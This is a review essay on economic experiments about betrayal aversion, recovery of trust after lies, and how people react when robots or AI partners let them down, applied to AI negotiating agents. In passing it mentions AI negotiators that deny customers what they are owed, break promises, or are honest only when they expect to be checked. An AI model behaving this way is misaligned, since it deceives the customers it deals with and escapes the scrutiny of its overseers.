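Another objection is that people may dislike unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity, more than they dislike betrayal. Bohnet and Zeckhauser thought their method ruled this out, because a threshold is the lowest odds a person would accept, whatever the actual odds turn out to be. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) reply in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion* that this holds only for ideally rational players. Real participants set their threshold before they learn the true share of trustworthy people, and probably see the whole task as one complicated gamble. Their guesses about that share can then affect the threshold, even though logically they shouldn't.

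Li and colleagues used another method with 248 students in Rotterdam. The students bet on one of three things: which letter was on a hidden card, which of three snacks a fellow student would choose, or whether a fellow student in a trust game would be fair, selfish or something in between. For each bet, the researchers found the known chance of winning €15 that the student considered equally good. With the cards, this was about 33 per cent for a bet on one letter and about 60 per cent for a bet on two. The two figures should add up to 100 for someone who does not mind ambiguity, so the 7-point shortfall measures the students' dislike of it. The average shortfall was 1 point for the snacks and minus 5 for the trust game, neither significantly different from zero, so the students showed no significant dislike of uncertainty about people, whether or not it involved betrayal.

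This is good evidence that the threshold method can mix up several attitudes, but weaker evidence that betrayal does not hurt. The students were making side bets on how another player would behave, and they could win €15 by betting that the player would be selfish. Losing such a bet is not much like being cheated by that player.

The same study found that people distinguished less between likely and unlikely outcomes when these depended on someone's trustworthiness. The Cornell results fit this well, since raising the chance of success from 46 to 80 per cent increased betting by 49 percentage points but trusting by only 16. This weaker response may be a bigger problem for calibration than betrayal aversion, because it suggests that people will adjust their behaviour too little when they learn that a trustee is more or less honest than they thought.

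### Does the other party have to mean it?

Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledged that, besides disliking betrayal, people might dislike giving up control to someone else, which would also make their threshold higher with a stranger than with an urn. Butler and Miller (2015), in *Social Risk and the Dimensionality of Intentions*, tested this by splitting intention into three parts: acting, foreseeing the result and wanting it. They used the 10, 15 and 8 payoffs, in euros, with 158 students in Milan.

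The average threshold was 0.54 when the other player knowingly chose between the fair and the selfish outcome, and 0.47 when a random-number generator chose. In a third version, the other player picked one of 17 cells without knowing that a game was going on, and so served as a human randomiser. The threshold was then 0.50, not significantly different from the threshold with the generator. If people disliked giving up control to a human, it should have been clearly higher than with the generator.

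In the last version, the other player knew the payoffs, and so had a reason to hope for the selfish outcome, but had to pick a cell without seeing what was in it. Surprisingly, the threshold fell to 0.37, well below the one for pure chance. People preferred a possibly greedy partner choosing blindly to a random draw. Butler and Miller relate this to psychological research on how people judge one another's warmth and competence. Each version had about 40 people, so the result needs repeating.

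Butler and Miller also discuss an experiment by Humphrey and Mondorf, which found that people were just as reluctant to rely on someone who could not intend the outcome. The other player determined the outcome by guessing whether the participant's birth year was odd or even. Butler and Miller object that participants may have thought the other player could guess better than chance, in which case the outcome could still have seemed partly intentional.

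People probably do dislike betrayal in itself, but other motives can outweigh that dislike. When researchers ask for thresholds, people tend to demand better odds from a stranger who can knowingly cheat them than from a random draw, by 22 percentage points in the first American study and 7 in Milan. When researchers ask whether people will trust a particular stranger, the gap can disappear or reverse, so the figure of 0.33 applies to only one way of asking the question.

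### Replacing the stranger with a machine

*Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, 2025) is the most direct test with a machine. Participants played a trust game with either a human trustee or a machine that made fair and selfish choices as often as humans did. They trusted the machine more. Their expectations of the trustee's behaviour and their comfort with the uncertainty were the same in both cases, so neither explains the difference. Facial-expression software also detected more anger towards human trustees while participants were still deciding. This fits the idea that people anticipate how betrayal will feel and expect to feel it less with a machine.

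Earlier work is less consistent. Li and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Houser and others that found no difference between relying on human decisions and on random computer ones. Fetchenhauer and Dunning cite a related experiment in which people's general attitude to risk predicted how much they invested when a computer set the return, but not when a person did. This suggests that people treated the computer, but not the person, as a gamble, even if they invested similar amounts.

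Aimone, Houser and Weber (2014), in *Neural Signature of Betrayal Aversion*, compared brain activity during decisions that exposed people to betrayal by a human partner with activity during decisions in which a computer mediated between the players. Activity in the insula, a region involved in unpleasant feelings, differed between the two. But only 30 people made their choices in the scanner, and insula activity is not a simple measure of betrayal. Stanley, Dwamena and colleagues (2026), in *Betrayal and unfairness are linked through insula-valuation network dynamics*, scanned 132 adults and found that betrayal and unfair offers activated overlapping parts of the left insula, though people who responded strongly to one did not tend to respond strongly to the other.

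The more recent *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation* (Tang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which students in China decided whether to risk small sums, from ¥0.2 to ¥1, at stated odds of 10 to 90 per cent. Success doubled the stake and failure halved it. In one task, chance determined the outcome. In the other, a partner did, by either cooperating or taking half the stake. Participants took fewer risks in the second task. In a statistical model of their choices, betrayal accounted for more of this reluctance than the financial loss did.

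Participants also reported feeling worse after losing to a partner than after losing to chance (rated 3.1 against 3.8), but better after winning with a partner than after winning alone (8.3 against 7.8). These ratings support the suspicion that thresholds reflect both a dislike of betrayal and a pleasure in having trust honoured.

The reviews the journal eLife published with *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation* give good reasons to be cautious about the title's claim. The two tasks differed in what the partner received and in who was responsible for the loss, so the model's "betrayal" term may include envy or a dislike of inequality. One reviewer noticed that the term seemed to be zero for about half the participants. The paper reports 49 participants in one place and 42 in another, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. They have promised further checks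 and more cautious claims.

That experiment had neither a machine partner nor a human one. The researchers told participants that the odds came from real people's earlier decisions, but the odds were randomly generated. Six participants voiced doubts. If the rest believed the story, that belief was enough to make them more cautious and to make losing feel worse. A chatbot like Toronto's "Quinn" could trigger betrayal aversion in the same way as long as customers believe it is a member of staff.

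### Is a chatbot that makes promises more like an urn or a stranger?

The machines in these studies chose an outcome without communicating, whereas an AI negotiator explains itself and gives assurances, which may include promises such as "I can hold this price until Friday". Bohnet and colleagues argue that an intentional betrayal can break a promise or violate a duty, which adds a second loss to the financial one. Their trust game contained no promises, so its estimates exclude any further loss from a broken promise.

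Researchers disagree about whether betrayal requires intent. Some think a betrayer must intend to betray out of self-interest, while others think violating the norms of a trusting relationship is enough (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015, *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*). On the second view, even an object can betray someone, and so can an AI negotiator that breaks its word.

Under the first view, the question is again whether the negotiator acts, foresees and wants. An AI negotiator acts, since its messages and offers determine the result. It can also have the relevant knowledge. In the customer-service tests described earlier, researchers confirmed that models knew what a customer was owed before denying it. Whether software wants anything is disputed, but the company that deploys it does want the money. In the risky dictator game, people hardly minded that their bad luck meant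 $22 for someone else, but that player was a bystander. A company writes its agent's instructions, so a customer could reasonably feel that the company had betrayed them through the agent.

On balance, these points suggest that a talking agent is closer to a human stranger than a silent machine is, at least for people who take its words at face value. An experiment could check this by keeping the prizes and stated odds the same and changing only the decider: an urn, a person, a silent AI agent, or an AI agent that has promised to be fair. If the threshold for the promising agent matched the one for the urn, people would be ignoring its promise. If it rose towards the level for a person, they would be treating a broken promise as betrayal. Another version could give the proceeds of a selfish choice to a company in one condition and to nobody in the other, to test whether people need a human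 beneficiary to feel cheated.

Such an experiment should also include a yes-or-no decision, given the Cornell results, and it should have more participants than most of the studies above. If answers vary as much as they did in the six countries, each version needs about 47 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.15. Detecting a gap half that size would take about 190 people per version.

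Fear of betrayal can be useful, even though it makes people pass up profitable deals. Aimone and Houser (2011), in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, found that groups with betrayal-averse members achieved more reciprocity and more profitable exchange than groups without them. A plausible reason is that trustees behave better when people are quick to withhold trust. If people turned out to fear betrayal less from machines, they would pass up fewer profitable deals. But if customers dismiss a chatbot's broken promises as bad luck, the company behind it has less reason to prevent them.

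### When the betrayer is on one's own side

Betrayal by one's own delegate may hurt more than betrayal by a stranger's agent. Research on this began with a 2003 study, described by Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, in which Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars that differed only in their airbags. With the first airbag, the risk of dying in a serious accident was 2 per cent. With the second, it was 1 per cent, plus a very small risk that the airbag itself would kill the driver. The second car was safer as long as that added risk was below one percentage point, yet many people preferred the first. They were willing to accept a higher overall risk of death to avoid being killed by a device meant to protect them.

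The same reasoning could lead people to reject a useful delegate. Suppose a delegate usually saves its user $60 on a purchase, but one time in a hundred it sides with the seller and costs the user $500. On average, it saves about $54. A person who could save only $30 by haggling alone might still prefer to do so, just as some people preferred the weaker airbag.

Whether this would be a mistake depends on what counts as a harm. *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2005), a reply to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues that if the prospect of betrayal is itself distressing, it can make sense to give something up to avoid it, as people do to avoid other kinds of distress. This defence is easier to accept when people give up $24 than when they accept a doubled risk of death.

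The comparison between airbags and delegates is limited because an airbag protects its owner from death, while a shopping agent protects them from overpaying. Being on the same side may also not be enough to make betrayal worse. Polipciuc, in *Group identity and betrayal* (2022), found that people randomly assigned to social groups were no more averse to betrayal by members of their own group than by outsiders. But group members have no particular duty to look after one another's money, whereas an airbag or a delegate exists to protect its user. If that duty is what matters, people should mind betrayal by their own delegate more than an equally costly betrayal by the seller's agent.

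Later experiments suggest when the reaction might be weaker. In *Safety First?* (2011), Koehler and Gershoff found that people chose the safer product more often when they were deciding for someone else, when the risks were presented visually, or when the betrayal was an omission rather than an action. A purchasing manager choosing a delegate for a firm might therefore worry less about betrayal than a shopper choosing one for personal use. A delegate that fails to mention a cheaper iPhone might also seem less treacherous than one that says there isn't any, even though the buyer pays $900 in both cases.

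## How does trust between people recover after a lie?

Most studies of betrayal aversion examine only the decision to trust, before any betrayal. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) exposed 262 people to two betrayals and then several rounds of fair treatment, and tracked whether they trusted their partner again. Half also received false promises before the betrayals, so the experiment can compare betrayal with and without a lie. The participants believed they were dealing with a person, so this is not evidence about machines. But they exchanged short written messages with a stranger they never saw, much as a customer does with a negotiating chatbot.

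### Two betrayals, then fair play

Each participant played a version of the trust game with the same partner for seven rounds. Each round, the participant had $6 to keep or pass on. (They could also keep $3 and give the partner $3, but few did.) If they passed on the $6, it tripled to $18, and the partner could return $18, $12, $9, $6 or nothing. If the partner returns either a fair $9 or nothing, passing the money on earns more on average than keeping it only when the chance of getting $9 back is above two thirds, since two thirds of $9 is $6.

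The partner did not exist. The researchers had decided in advance that it would return nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in every later round. Both players supposedly wrote down what they would do in each round, so participants who kept their money still found out what the partner would have returned, and from round 3 on they learned that trusting would have earned them more.

Half of the participants received a note before each betrayal. The first read, "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you", and the second read, "I'll really return $12 this time". The other half got a sheet on which the partner had declined to send a message. Before round 3, each half split into four groups of 30 to 39 people, which received a promise, an apology, both or neither. In the promise, the partner pledged to return $9 "every round, including the last one". In the apology, the partner began with "I really screwed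 up" and said sorry for trying to take so much.

The early lies made participants more likely to pass the money. The earnings in the paper imply that, in the first two rounds, participants passed it 66 per cent of the time when they had received a promise and 45 per cent of the time when they had not.

Participants also rated their trust after every decision, and the ratings closely matched their choices. Only 24 of the 262 ever gave a higher rating in a round when they kept the money than in one when they passed it.

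### A model of recovery

To describe the recovery, Schweitzer and colleagues fitted a curve to each group's decisions. The curve predicts log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a 50 per cent chance of passing the money, 3 means 95 per cent and −3 means 5 per cent. The log-odds for one person in round r are:

Round 2: a + A − B − X

Rounds 3 to 6: a + A − B × e^(−d(r − 3))

Round 7: a + A − B × e^(−3d) + Y

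The term a is the person's general readiness to trust. A is the level trust would reach if the fair rounds went on forever. B is how far trust has to climb from round 3 to reach A, and d is how fast it climbs. Y is the change in round 7, which the researchers announced as the last. X is the jump between rounds 2 and 3, before the partner has done anything fair, so it is supposed to capture the effect of words alone. But X may also reflect the fact that participants learned between those two decisions that the partner had kept everything a second time.

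For the group that received no messages, the estimates were A = 4.37, B = 7.40, d = 0.745 and Y = −3.25. With these values, a person of average readiness to trust (a = 0) would have a 5 per cent chance of passing the money in round 3, 70 per cent in round 4, 94 per cent in round 5 and 97 per cent in round 6, approaching 99 per cent. In the last round, the chance would fall to 58 per cent, presumably because a partner has less reason to be fair when no rounds remain.

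If the same person hears two lies and no later message, their probability of trusting in rounds 3 to 6 is 6, 54, 58 and 59 per cent, and 59 per cent is also the long-run level. With or without the lies, this person's trust recovers sharply after a single fair return, but after the lies it then barely rises further. The averages for whole groups are slightly different because people vary in how readily they trust. In the long run, the average probability of trusting is 89 per cent without lies and 52 per cent with them. This drop of 37 percentage points is the paper's main result.

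### What the promise and the apology did

The table shows how often each group passed the money in rounds 3 to 6 and the model's estimate of each group's long-run level. Both come from the earnings that Schweitzer and colleagues report.

| Message before round 3 | Rounds 3–6, no lies | Rounds 3–6, after lies | Long run, no lies | Long run, after lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 36% | 89% | 52% |
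| Promise | 85% | 47% | 90% | 60% |
| Apology | 62% | 39% | 92% | 58% |
| Promise and apology | 79% | 50% | 86% | 73% |

When the partner had not lied earlier, the promise raised trust in round 3 by 58 percentage points compared with silence, even though the partner had just cheated twice. The advantage shrank to 35 points in round 4 and 7 in round 6, and it disappeared in the long run as people who had received no promise saw enough fair returns to catch up. The 58-point estimate may be slightly too high, since the promise group was already 13 points more trusting in round 2, before the promise.

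After the partner had lied, the same promise raised trust in round 3 by only about 7 points. The gain was never much larger in later rounds, even though the partner was now keeping the promise.

The apology alone had almost no effect on trust. In round 3, it raised trust by 6 points among people who had heard no lies, a difference that could be due to chance, and did not raise it among those who had been lied to. The comparison is somewhat biased against the apology, however. An early draft by Schweitzer and colleagues covered 184 people and had no apology-only groups. The researchers recruited those groups later, and the one that had heard no lies was 10 points less trusting in round 2 than its comparison group.

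The apology was also limited, because the partner was sorry for taking too much but didn't mention the lies or offer any money back. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found larger effects partly because their apologies included a promise to behave better, or because people were judging a story rather than someone who had cheated them. Tomlinson (2012), in *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust*, also separated apologies from promises in a trust game and found that the effect of one depended on the presence of the other. *Apologies Repair Trust via Perceived Trustworthiness and Negative Emotions* cites trust-game studies in which adults who received an apology were more willing to trust the same partner again. So we shouldn't conclude from this experiment that apologies between people are useless.

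Lying lost the liar money overall, but only because the game continued. Averaged over the four message conditions, the partner's choices would have earned the liar $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for a non-liar. In rounds 3 to 6, the liar would have earned $3.95 a round and the non-liar $6.48. The lies therefore brought in an extra $7.14 and then cost $10.12. A liar who could leave after round 2, like a seller who never expects to see a customer again, would have kept the profit.

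### How long is "never"?

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers", which is a strong claim to base on seven rounds. By their round 6 decision, participants had seen only three fair returns since the betrayals. The gap at that point is well established, at 36 percentage points with a standard error of 7. The long-run gap is almost the same size, but its standard error is 17 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 70. Three fair rounds were not enough to undo two lies, but the data can't show whether a much longer run would be.

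The paper also says that trust stays damaged even when the deceived person receives both a promise and an apology. But in the groups that received both, the long-run estimates are 73 per cent after lies and 86 per cent without, a gap of about 12 points, or about four people in a group of 31. The estimates are too noisy to show either that the two messages together closed most of the gap or that a gap remained.

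Some of the lasting distrust might also come from losing money rather than from being lied to. The false promises persuaded more people to pass their money in the first two rounds, so more of them lost it. Many people in the other groups kept their $6 and only learned that the partner would have cheated them. However, Schweitzer and colleagues found that people who trusted early, and so lost money, tended to recover trust faster than others.

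In some ways the experiment made recovery too easy. A scripted partner never slips, and participants saw every fair return, even when they had not taken a risk. Someone who stops dealing with a dishonest supplier usually gets no such evidence. The partners were also strangers, and Schweitzer and colleagues cite theoretical work predicting that violations do more damage in established relationships.

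The final survey sometimes shows what people had concluded better than their choices do. It averaged four ratings of the partner, for trust, integrity, honesty and reliability, on a seven-point scale. Among people who received no message before round 3, the liar scored 2.2 and the partner who had cheated in silence scored 3.5. This gap should not close completely, because the liar was less honest. A partner who had not lied earlier, and who promised to return $9 and then did so five times, scored 4.8. People gave some credit for a kept promise even when it no longer affected whether they passed the money.

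Researchers have since mostly studied other questions, so the evidence for lasting harm from a lie still seems to come largely from these eight groups. Repeating the experiment with 20 fair rounds and a few hundred people in each group would give much stronger evidence on whether the harm lasts.

### Were the deceived too suspicious?

Bayes' rule gives a way to judge whether the people who heard the lies were holding a grudge. Consider someone who starts with no idea how the partner will behave, assumes that the partner has some fixed tendency to be fair, and just counts. A standard formula for this case puts the chance of another fair return at:

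(fair returns so far + 1) / (all returns so far + 2)

After two betrayals, the chance of a fair return is 1/4. In round 6, after three fair returns, it is 4/7, or 57 per cent, which is still below the two thirds needed to make passing worthwhile. The chance reaches two thirds only in round 8, so this person would keep the $6 in every round from the third to the seventh.

By that standard, the people who heard lies were not especially suspicious, since they passed the money 36 per cent of the time in rounds 3 to 6 even without a new promise. The 57 per cent rate among people who had been cheated without being lied to is more surprising. But the standard is harsh, because it gives the first two rounds as much weight as the latest two. Anyone who thought their partner had changed strategy after round 2 would be right to give the later rounds more weight.

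A permanent ceiling on trust would be harder to justify, because in the counting formula enough fair returns eventually outweigh any two betrayals. The exception is a partner who plays fair only to cheat later, like the negotiator that tells the truth when it expects to be checked. Every return in this game was visible, so a fair return is only weak evidence that a partner isn't waiting to cheat. The fall in trust in the last round suggests that many participants had thought of this, including some who had never been lied to.

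The reaction to the new promise is easier to defend. Suppose that after two betrayals there is a 30 per cent chance that the partner will be fair from now on, and that 80 per cent of partners who intend to be fair would promise it. If only 10 per cent of those who intend to keep cheating would make the same promise, then:

P(fair | promise) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

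That is enough to make passing worthwhile. But a partner who has twice used promises to cheat would presumably do it again. If cheats are as likely to promise as anyone else, the probability that a cheat promises rises from 0.1 to 0.8, and the chance stays at 0.3. The numbers are invented, but they produce the pattern in the experiment, where the promise had a large effect after silent cheating and hardly any after lies. People could therefore ignore a proven liar's next promise without holding a grudge.

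How much a fair round should count also depends on whether people can change. In *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery*, people who believed that moral character can change were more likely to trust again after an apology and trustworthy behaviour than those who believed it is fixed. A short message was enough to induce either belief. In Bayesian terms, the two groups start with different estimates of how often cheats reform, so the same evidence should lead them to different conclusions.

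None of this rules out betrayal aversion, because the experiment cannot distinguish between participants thinking their partner is less trustworthy and participants wanting more in return for taking the risk.

### Punishing a liar who makes a fair offer

In the trust game, people who refuse to trust are protecting themselves. Bargainers can also refuse an offer to punish a lie, and then both sides may lose a deal that would have benefited them. *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (Boles, Croson and Murnighan, 2000) studied this with 110 pairs of business students who bargained by computer and never learned who their partner was.

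Each pair played four ultimatum games in the same roles. The proposer divided $27, then $47, $25 and $13. A responder who refused an offer received a fallback payment ($2, $3, $5 or $1), while the proposer got nothing. The responder could send a message before the offer, and the proposer could send one with it. In two thirds of the conditions, the responder knew only that the pot was between $10 and $50, so a proposer could present a small share of a large pot as half of a small one.

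Proposers deceived responders in only 60 of 440 messages, but 48 of those were outright lies, such as a false figure for the pot. After the second game, the researchers told some responders how big the first two pots had really been. They then asked all the pairs, who had expected to play only two games, to play two more.

In the third game, responders who had just discovered a lie accepted only 36 per cent of offers, compared with 79 per cent among those whose partner had lied without being exposed. This was despite exposed liars offering more on average, at half of the pot against 45 per cent from unexposed liars. Responders who learned the size of earlier pots and found that the proposer had been honest accepted 77 per cent of offers, so learning the pot sizes was not enough to cause the refusals.

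Only 11 liars were exposed, so seven refusals produced the result. The test of whether exposure did more harm to liars than to honest proposers fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The direction of the effect is plausible, but the estimate of its exact size is unreliable.

Refusing an even split of $25 cost a responder $7.50, the difference between their $12.50 share and the $5 fallback. It also denied the proposer $12.50. Responders who had discovered a lie earned $6.45 on average in that game, compared with $11.05 for those who had been deceived but never found out.

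Some of these refusals may have been punishment for the old lie, and others for a new one that the responders wrongly suspected. Accepting an offer in an ultimatum game requires no trust, because the money is guaranteed, but judging whether the offer is fair requires knowing the size of the pot. The responders did not know the size of the third pot, and they had just learned that this proposer lied about pots. An offer of $12.50 is generous if the pot is $25 and stingy if it is $47. Being wrongly suspected is more frustrating for the proposer than being punished for the old lie, because an exposed liar who makes a fair offer has no believable way to say that it is fair.

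In *Cheap talk in bargaining experiments*, Croson, Boles and Murnighan (2003) also gave bargainers a chance to discover and punish lies. Lies and empty threats affected both offers and responses, in the short and long term, although standard bargaining models treat unverifiable messages as irrelevant.

A liar may get little warning of retaliation. In the third game of the 2000 experiment, responders voiced doubts about 20 per cent of the time, whether or not they had discovered a lie. The two groups differed only in whether they accepted or refused offers. A company that looked for complaints in its chat records could therefore miss customers who had caught its negotiator lying and stopped accepting its offers.

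The liars did little to repair the damage either. Exposed liars raised their offers by 20 per cent between the second and third games and unexposed liars by 10 per cent, but the difference was not significant. The two groups together made only seven apologies over the last two games, five of them after exposure.

*Building and Rebuilding Trust with Promises and Apologies* (Schniter, Sheremeta and Sznycer, 2012) studied games between real people who followed no script. Trustees promised a return, investors decided whether to invest, and the trustees then chose how much to give back. Among trustees who received an investment, 18.8 per cent broke their promise. That is about 36 people, based on the 229 pairs reported in *Predictable and predictive emotions*, which uses the same games. When the researchers announced an unexpected second game, the trustees who had broken their promises apologised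 and offered better terms than before.

On average, investing paid off in the second game as well as the first. Investors as a group could still profit by relying on unenforceable promises, even after nearly one in five trusted partners had broken one. But the average includes investors whose partners had kept their word, so it doesn't show that trusting a promise-breaker again was profitable.

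## Do people react differently when a machine has misled them?

The liars and promise-breakers in the experiments on trust recovery were all people, or scripted partners whom participants took for people. Testing whether people react the same way to a machine requires giving them the same bad treatment from both and comparing what they do next. In most studies that do this, the partner keeps the money or makes a low offer but doesn't lie. One study comes closer, with a robot that breaks its promises. None of the studies includes an AI negotiator that makes a false claim about a price or a rival bid.

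### Flawless, mindless or like a person

Researchers have three main ideas about how reactions to machines should differ from reactions to people, and the ideas conflict.

First, people expect machines to be nearly perfect, an attitude psychologists call the perfect automation schema. Someone who expects perfection has more to revise when a machine fails. Like the person in the earlier example who thinks honest software is almost never wrong, they should lose nearly all their trust after a single falsehood, while the same falsehood from a human clerk might justify only a small drop.

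Other researchers argue that machines lack intentions, so they can malfunction but cannot betray anyone. A robot that keeps the money costs its partner as much as a person would, but the partner has nobody to resent. On this view, people should react differently to machines than to humans after selfishness or a broken promise, but not after incompetence, since mistakes don't require intent.

The "computers as social actors" view is that people apply their social habits to machines, especially ones that seem to have a mind. If this is right, people should react to a machine's misconduct much as they would to a person's.

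| View of the machine | Trust after a mistake | Trust after a lie or broken promise | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| It should be flawless | Falls further than with a person | Falls further, if people see it as a fault in the machine | No clear prediction |
| It has no intentions | Falls about as far | Falls less | Less |
| It is like a person | Falls about as far | Falls about as far | About the same |

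The three views disagree most about lies, which is where there is least evidence.

### A robot that breaks its promise

In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues tested these ideas with 44 people. Participants lent up to $13 a round to a "runner", who told them beforehand what return to expect and used the money to collect boxes in a virtual maze. The runner was either a person in another room or a small humanoid robot on the participant's desk, though the researchers had recorded all the runs in advance.

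In rounds 3 and 4 of five, the runner let the participant down in one of three ways. Some runners performed badly, bumping into buildings and missing boxes. Others collected mostly red boxes, whose value only the runner could keep. The rest ran well but sent back less than they had promised. Participants got the same amount back whatever the reason for the poor return. The broken promise is the closest to a lie, although participants could not tell whether the runner had meant to keep it.

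Participants' ratings of the runner's ability, benevolence and integrity all fell sharply, and about as far for the robot as for the person. The effect sizes (partial eta squared) for the change over the rounds were 0.41 for ability, 0.45 for benevolence and 0.53 for integrity. Researchers usually call anything above 0.14 large. After a good final round, the ratings of benevolence and integrity rose but did not reach their earlier levels.

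Lending followed a different pattern. Participants lent similar amounts to both partners before the violations, but afterwards they cut their loans to the person more than their loans to the robot. The experiment cannot show whether lending would have recovered, because participants made their last loan before they saw the good final round.

The ratings fit the view that people treat robots like people, but the loans fit the view that robots cannot betray. Neither supports the idea that people expect robots to be perfect. Participants did not rate the robot as more able than the person at the start, and poor performance lowered the robot's ability rating no more than the person's.

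People may also judge a broken promise less harshly when a robot breaks it. Participants rated the robot's integrity above the person's in the broken-promise condition and below it in the poor-performance condition. This difference just missed statistical significance. The ratings were also averaged over four rounds, one of which came before the violation, so the difference may not be a reaction to the broken promise.

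The design makes the comparison harder to interpret. The robot moved and spoke beside the participant, while the human partner was out of sight and could not chat, so people may have lent more to the robot because they enjoyed its company more. Some may also have wondered why a robot would want money. The sample was also very small, with about seven people for each combination of partner and violation. With 22 people per partner, a simple comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.86 standard deviations, which is large. Alarcon and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They had also found no difference between human and machine partners in an earlier experiment with the same game, which makes the similar ratings a little more convincing.

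It is unclear whether seeming human helps a machine keep people's trust after it lets them down. Alarcon and colleagues describe a study by Ewart de Visser and others in which people lost trust in an unreliable adviser, but less so when it seemed more human. De Visser also co-wrote *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), whose title states nearly the opposite. Both are about mistakes, so we can infer little from them about how people would react to a friendly agent that lied.

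### Less anger over the same loss

People may stop trusting a partner because they are angry or because the partner does not pay. Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018), in *Trust in Humans and Robots*, asked 387 participants, mostly undergraduates, about their emotions after a single trust game. Each investor had $10 and played with a person, a robot, or a robot whose earnings went to a person. The robots picked at random from the amounts real people had returned for the same investment, and the investors knew this. Nobody made promises, so investors could not be lied to, even if they got a bad outcome.

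Investors sent about $6 on average in all three versions. The more they lost, the angrier they were, but this correlation was weaker with robots. It was 0.60 with a person, 0.28 with a robot playing for nobody and 0.42 with a robot playing for a person. Few people were very angry in any version, and average anger ranged from 1.5 to 1.8 on a five-point scale.

Schniter and colleagues conclude that robots provoke weaker social emotions, such as anger and gratitude, than people do, but the same non-social ones, such as frustration. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it seems, because the correlation between low earnings and frustration also fell, from 0.59 with a person to 0.33 and 0.38 with the two robots. That drop was not statistically significant and the drop for anger was, but the two drops look similar. Perhaps people were less emotional about the whole game when they played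 it with a robot.

In the three-stage bargaining experiment described earlier, Fu and colleagues found that people who bargained with GPT-5.4 also reported less anger and disappointment than those who bargained with another person. But they had less to be angry about, because bargaining with the AI ended with nothing for either side in 1.9 per cent of cases, compared with 8.5 per cent for bargaining between people.

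Research on blame supports the same conclusion. In a study cited by Alarcon and colleagues, people held robots responsible for mistakes, but less than they did humans in the same situation. Together, these results make it fairly likely that people get less angry at a machine than at a person over the same loss. They do not show that this holds when the machine has talked people into taking the risk.

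### Slower to give up on an AI

Schniter and colleagues suggested that if robots provoke less anger, people might stay longer with a robot that often fails to pay. Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, found a similar pattern in a repeated trust game. Their 148 participants played 20 rounds with each of six trustees, some labelled human and some AI. The trustees again made no promises, and a program decided at random whether each one paid back, with a probability of 25, 50 or 75 per cent.

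Participants were equally willing to invest in humans and AIs at the start. As the rounds went on, they invested more often in the AIs and were less likely to stop investing in them after a loss. After a successful investment, they treated humans and AIs alike.

To explain the difference, Tan and colleagues fitted a reinforcement learning model, which assumes that people adjust their expectations after each round. In its simplest form:

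new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − old expectation)

The outcome is 1 if the trustee pays and 0 if not. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 0.6 chance of being paid, but the trustee doesn't pay. With a learning rate of 0.3, the investor's expectation falls to 0.42. With a rate of 0.15, it falls only to 0.51. After three losses in a row, the expectations would be 0.21 and 0.37. These rates are invented, but participants in the study did have a lower learning rate for bad outcomes with AIs than with humans. The rate for good outcomes did not differ significantly.

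Participants' choices were also more random with AIs, meaning they followed expectations less closely. This randomness can look like forgiveness, but it is probably not the whole explanation. It would lead people to invest in bad trustees more often than they should and in good trustees less often, whereas the estimated long-run level of investment was higher for AIs whatever their chance of paying.

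This tolerance was miscalibrated, because the human and AI trustees followed the same probabilities and there was no reason to treat them differently. Investment in humans fell faster the less often they paid, as it should. With AIs, the chance of paying made no significant difference to how investment changed over time. A person who reacted this way to real agents would keep dealing for too long with one that rarely paid.

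An AI's lack of intentions would explain why people are less angry with it, but not obviously why they learn more slowly from its failures. A slot machine has no intentions either, but a run of losses is still evidence of how often it pays out. Participants may have dismissed the AI's failures as glitches that would not happen again, which is often a mistake with a program whose settings are fixed.

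In an earlier experiment, a game where players entrusted coins to each other, Wu, Paeng and colleagues (2016) found that people cooperated with robots and humans at similar rates but came to trust the robots more completely.

People may be less patient with an AI that can talk. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that agents built on language models won as much cooperation as humans do when the agents were fair, if imperfectly so, but not when they were selfish. The benchmark was cooperation between people in general, so this does not show that people punish a selfish AI more than an equally selfish person. People also treat machines less generously before anything has gone wrong. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), players merely labelled as AI earned about 18 per cent less.

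### Refusing an unfair offer

An unfair offer in an ultimatum game is bad treatment without deception, since the responder can see how the proposer wants to split the money. It is still relevant here because responders may refuse the offer to punish the proposer. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people punish machines less than humans, as much, or more.

The older view is that people punish machines less than they punish humans. According to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*, people often refuse offers of less than 40 per cent of the money from a human, but refuse significantly less often when they think the proposer is a computer. The 28 participants in *Money talks*, who received even splits and offers of 20 per cent, refused 34 per cent of offers from humans and 18 per cent of those from computers.

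*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) found a similar result in a much larger experiment, in which 626 people received a single offer of 10 cents out of a dollar. When they thought it came from an AI, 49.2 per cent accepted, compared with 37.5 per cent when they thought it came from a person. But about half of those who thought the offer came from an AI still refused it, giving up 10 cents to keep the machine from getting 90. Much of the refusal therefore did not depend on having a person to punish. Some people may dislike getting the smaller share, whoever proposes it.

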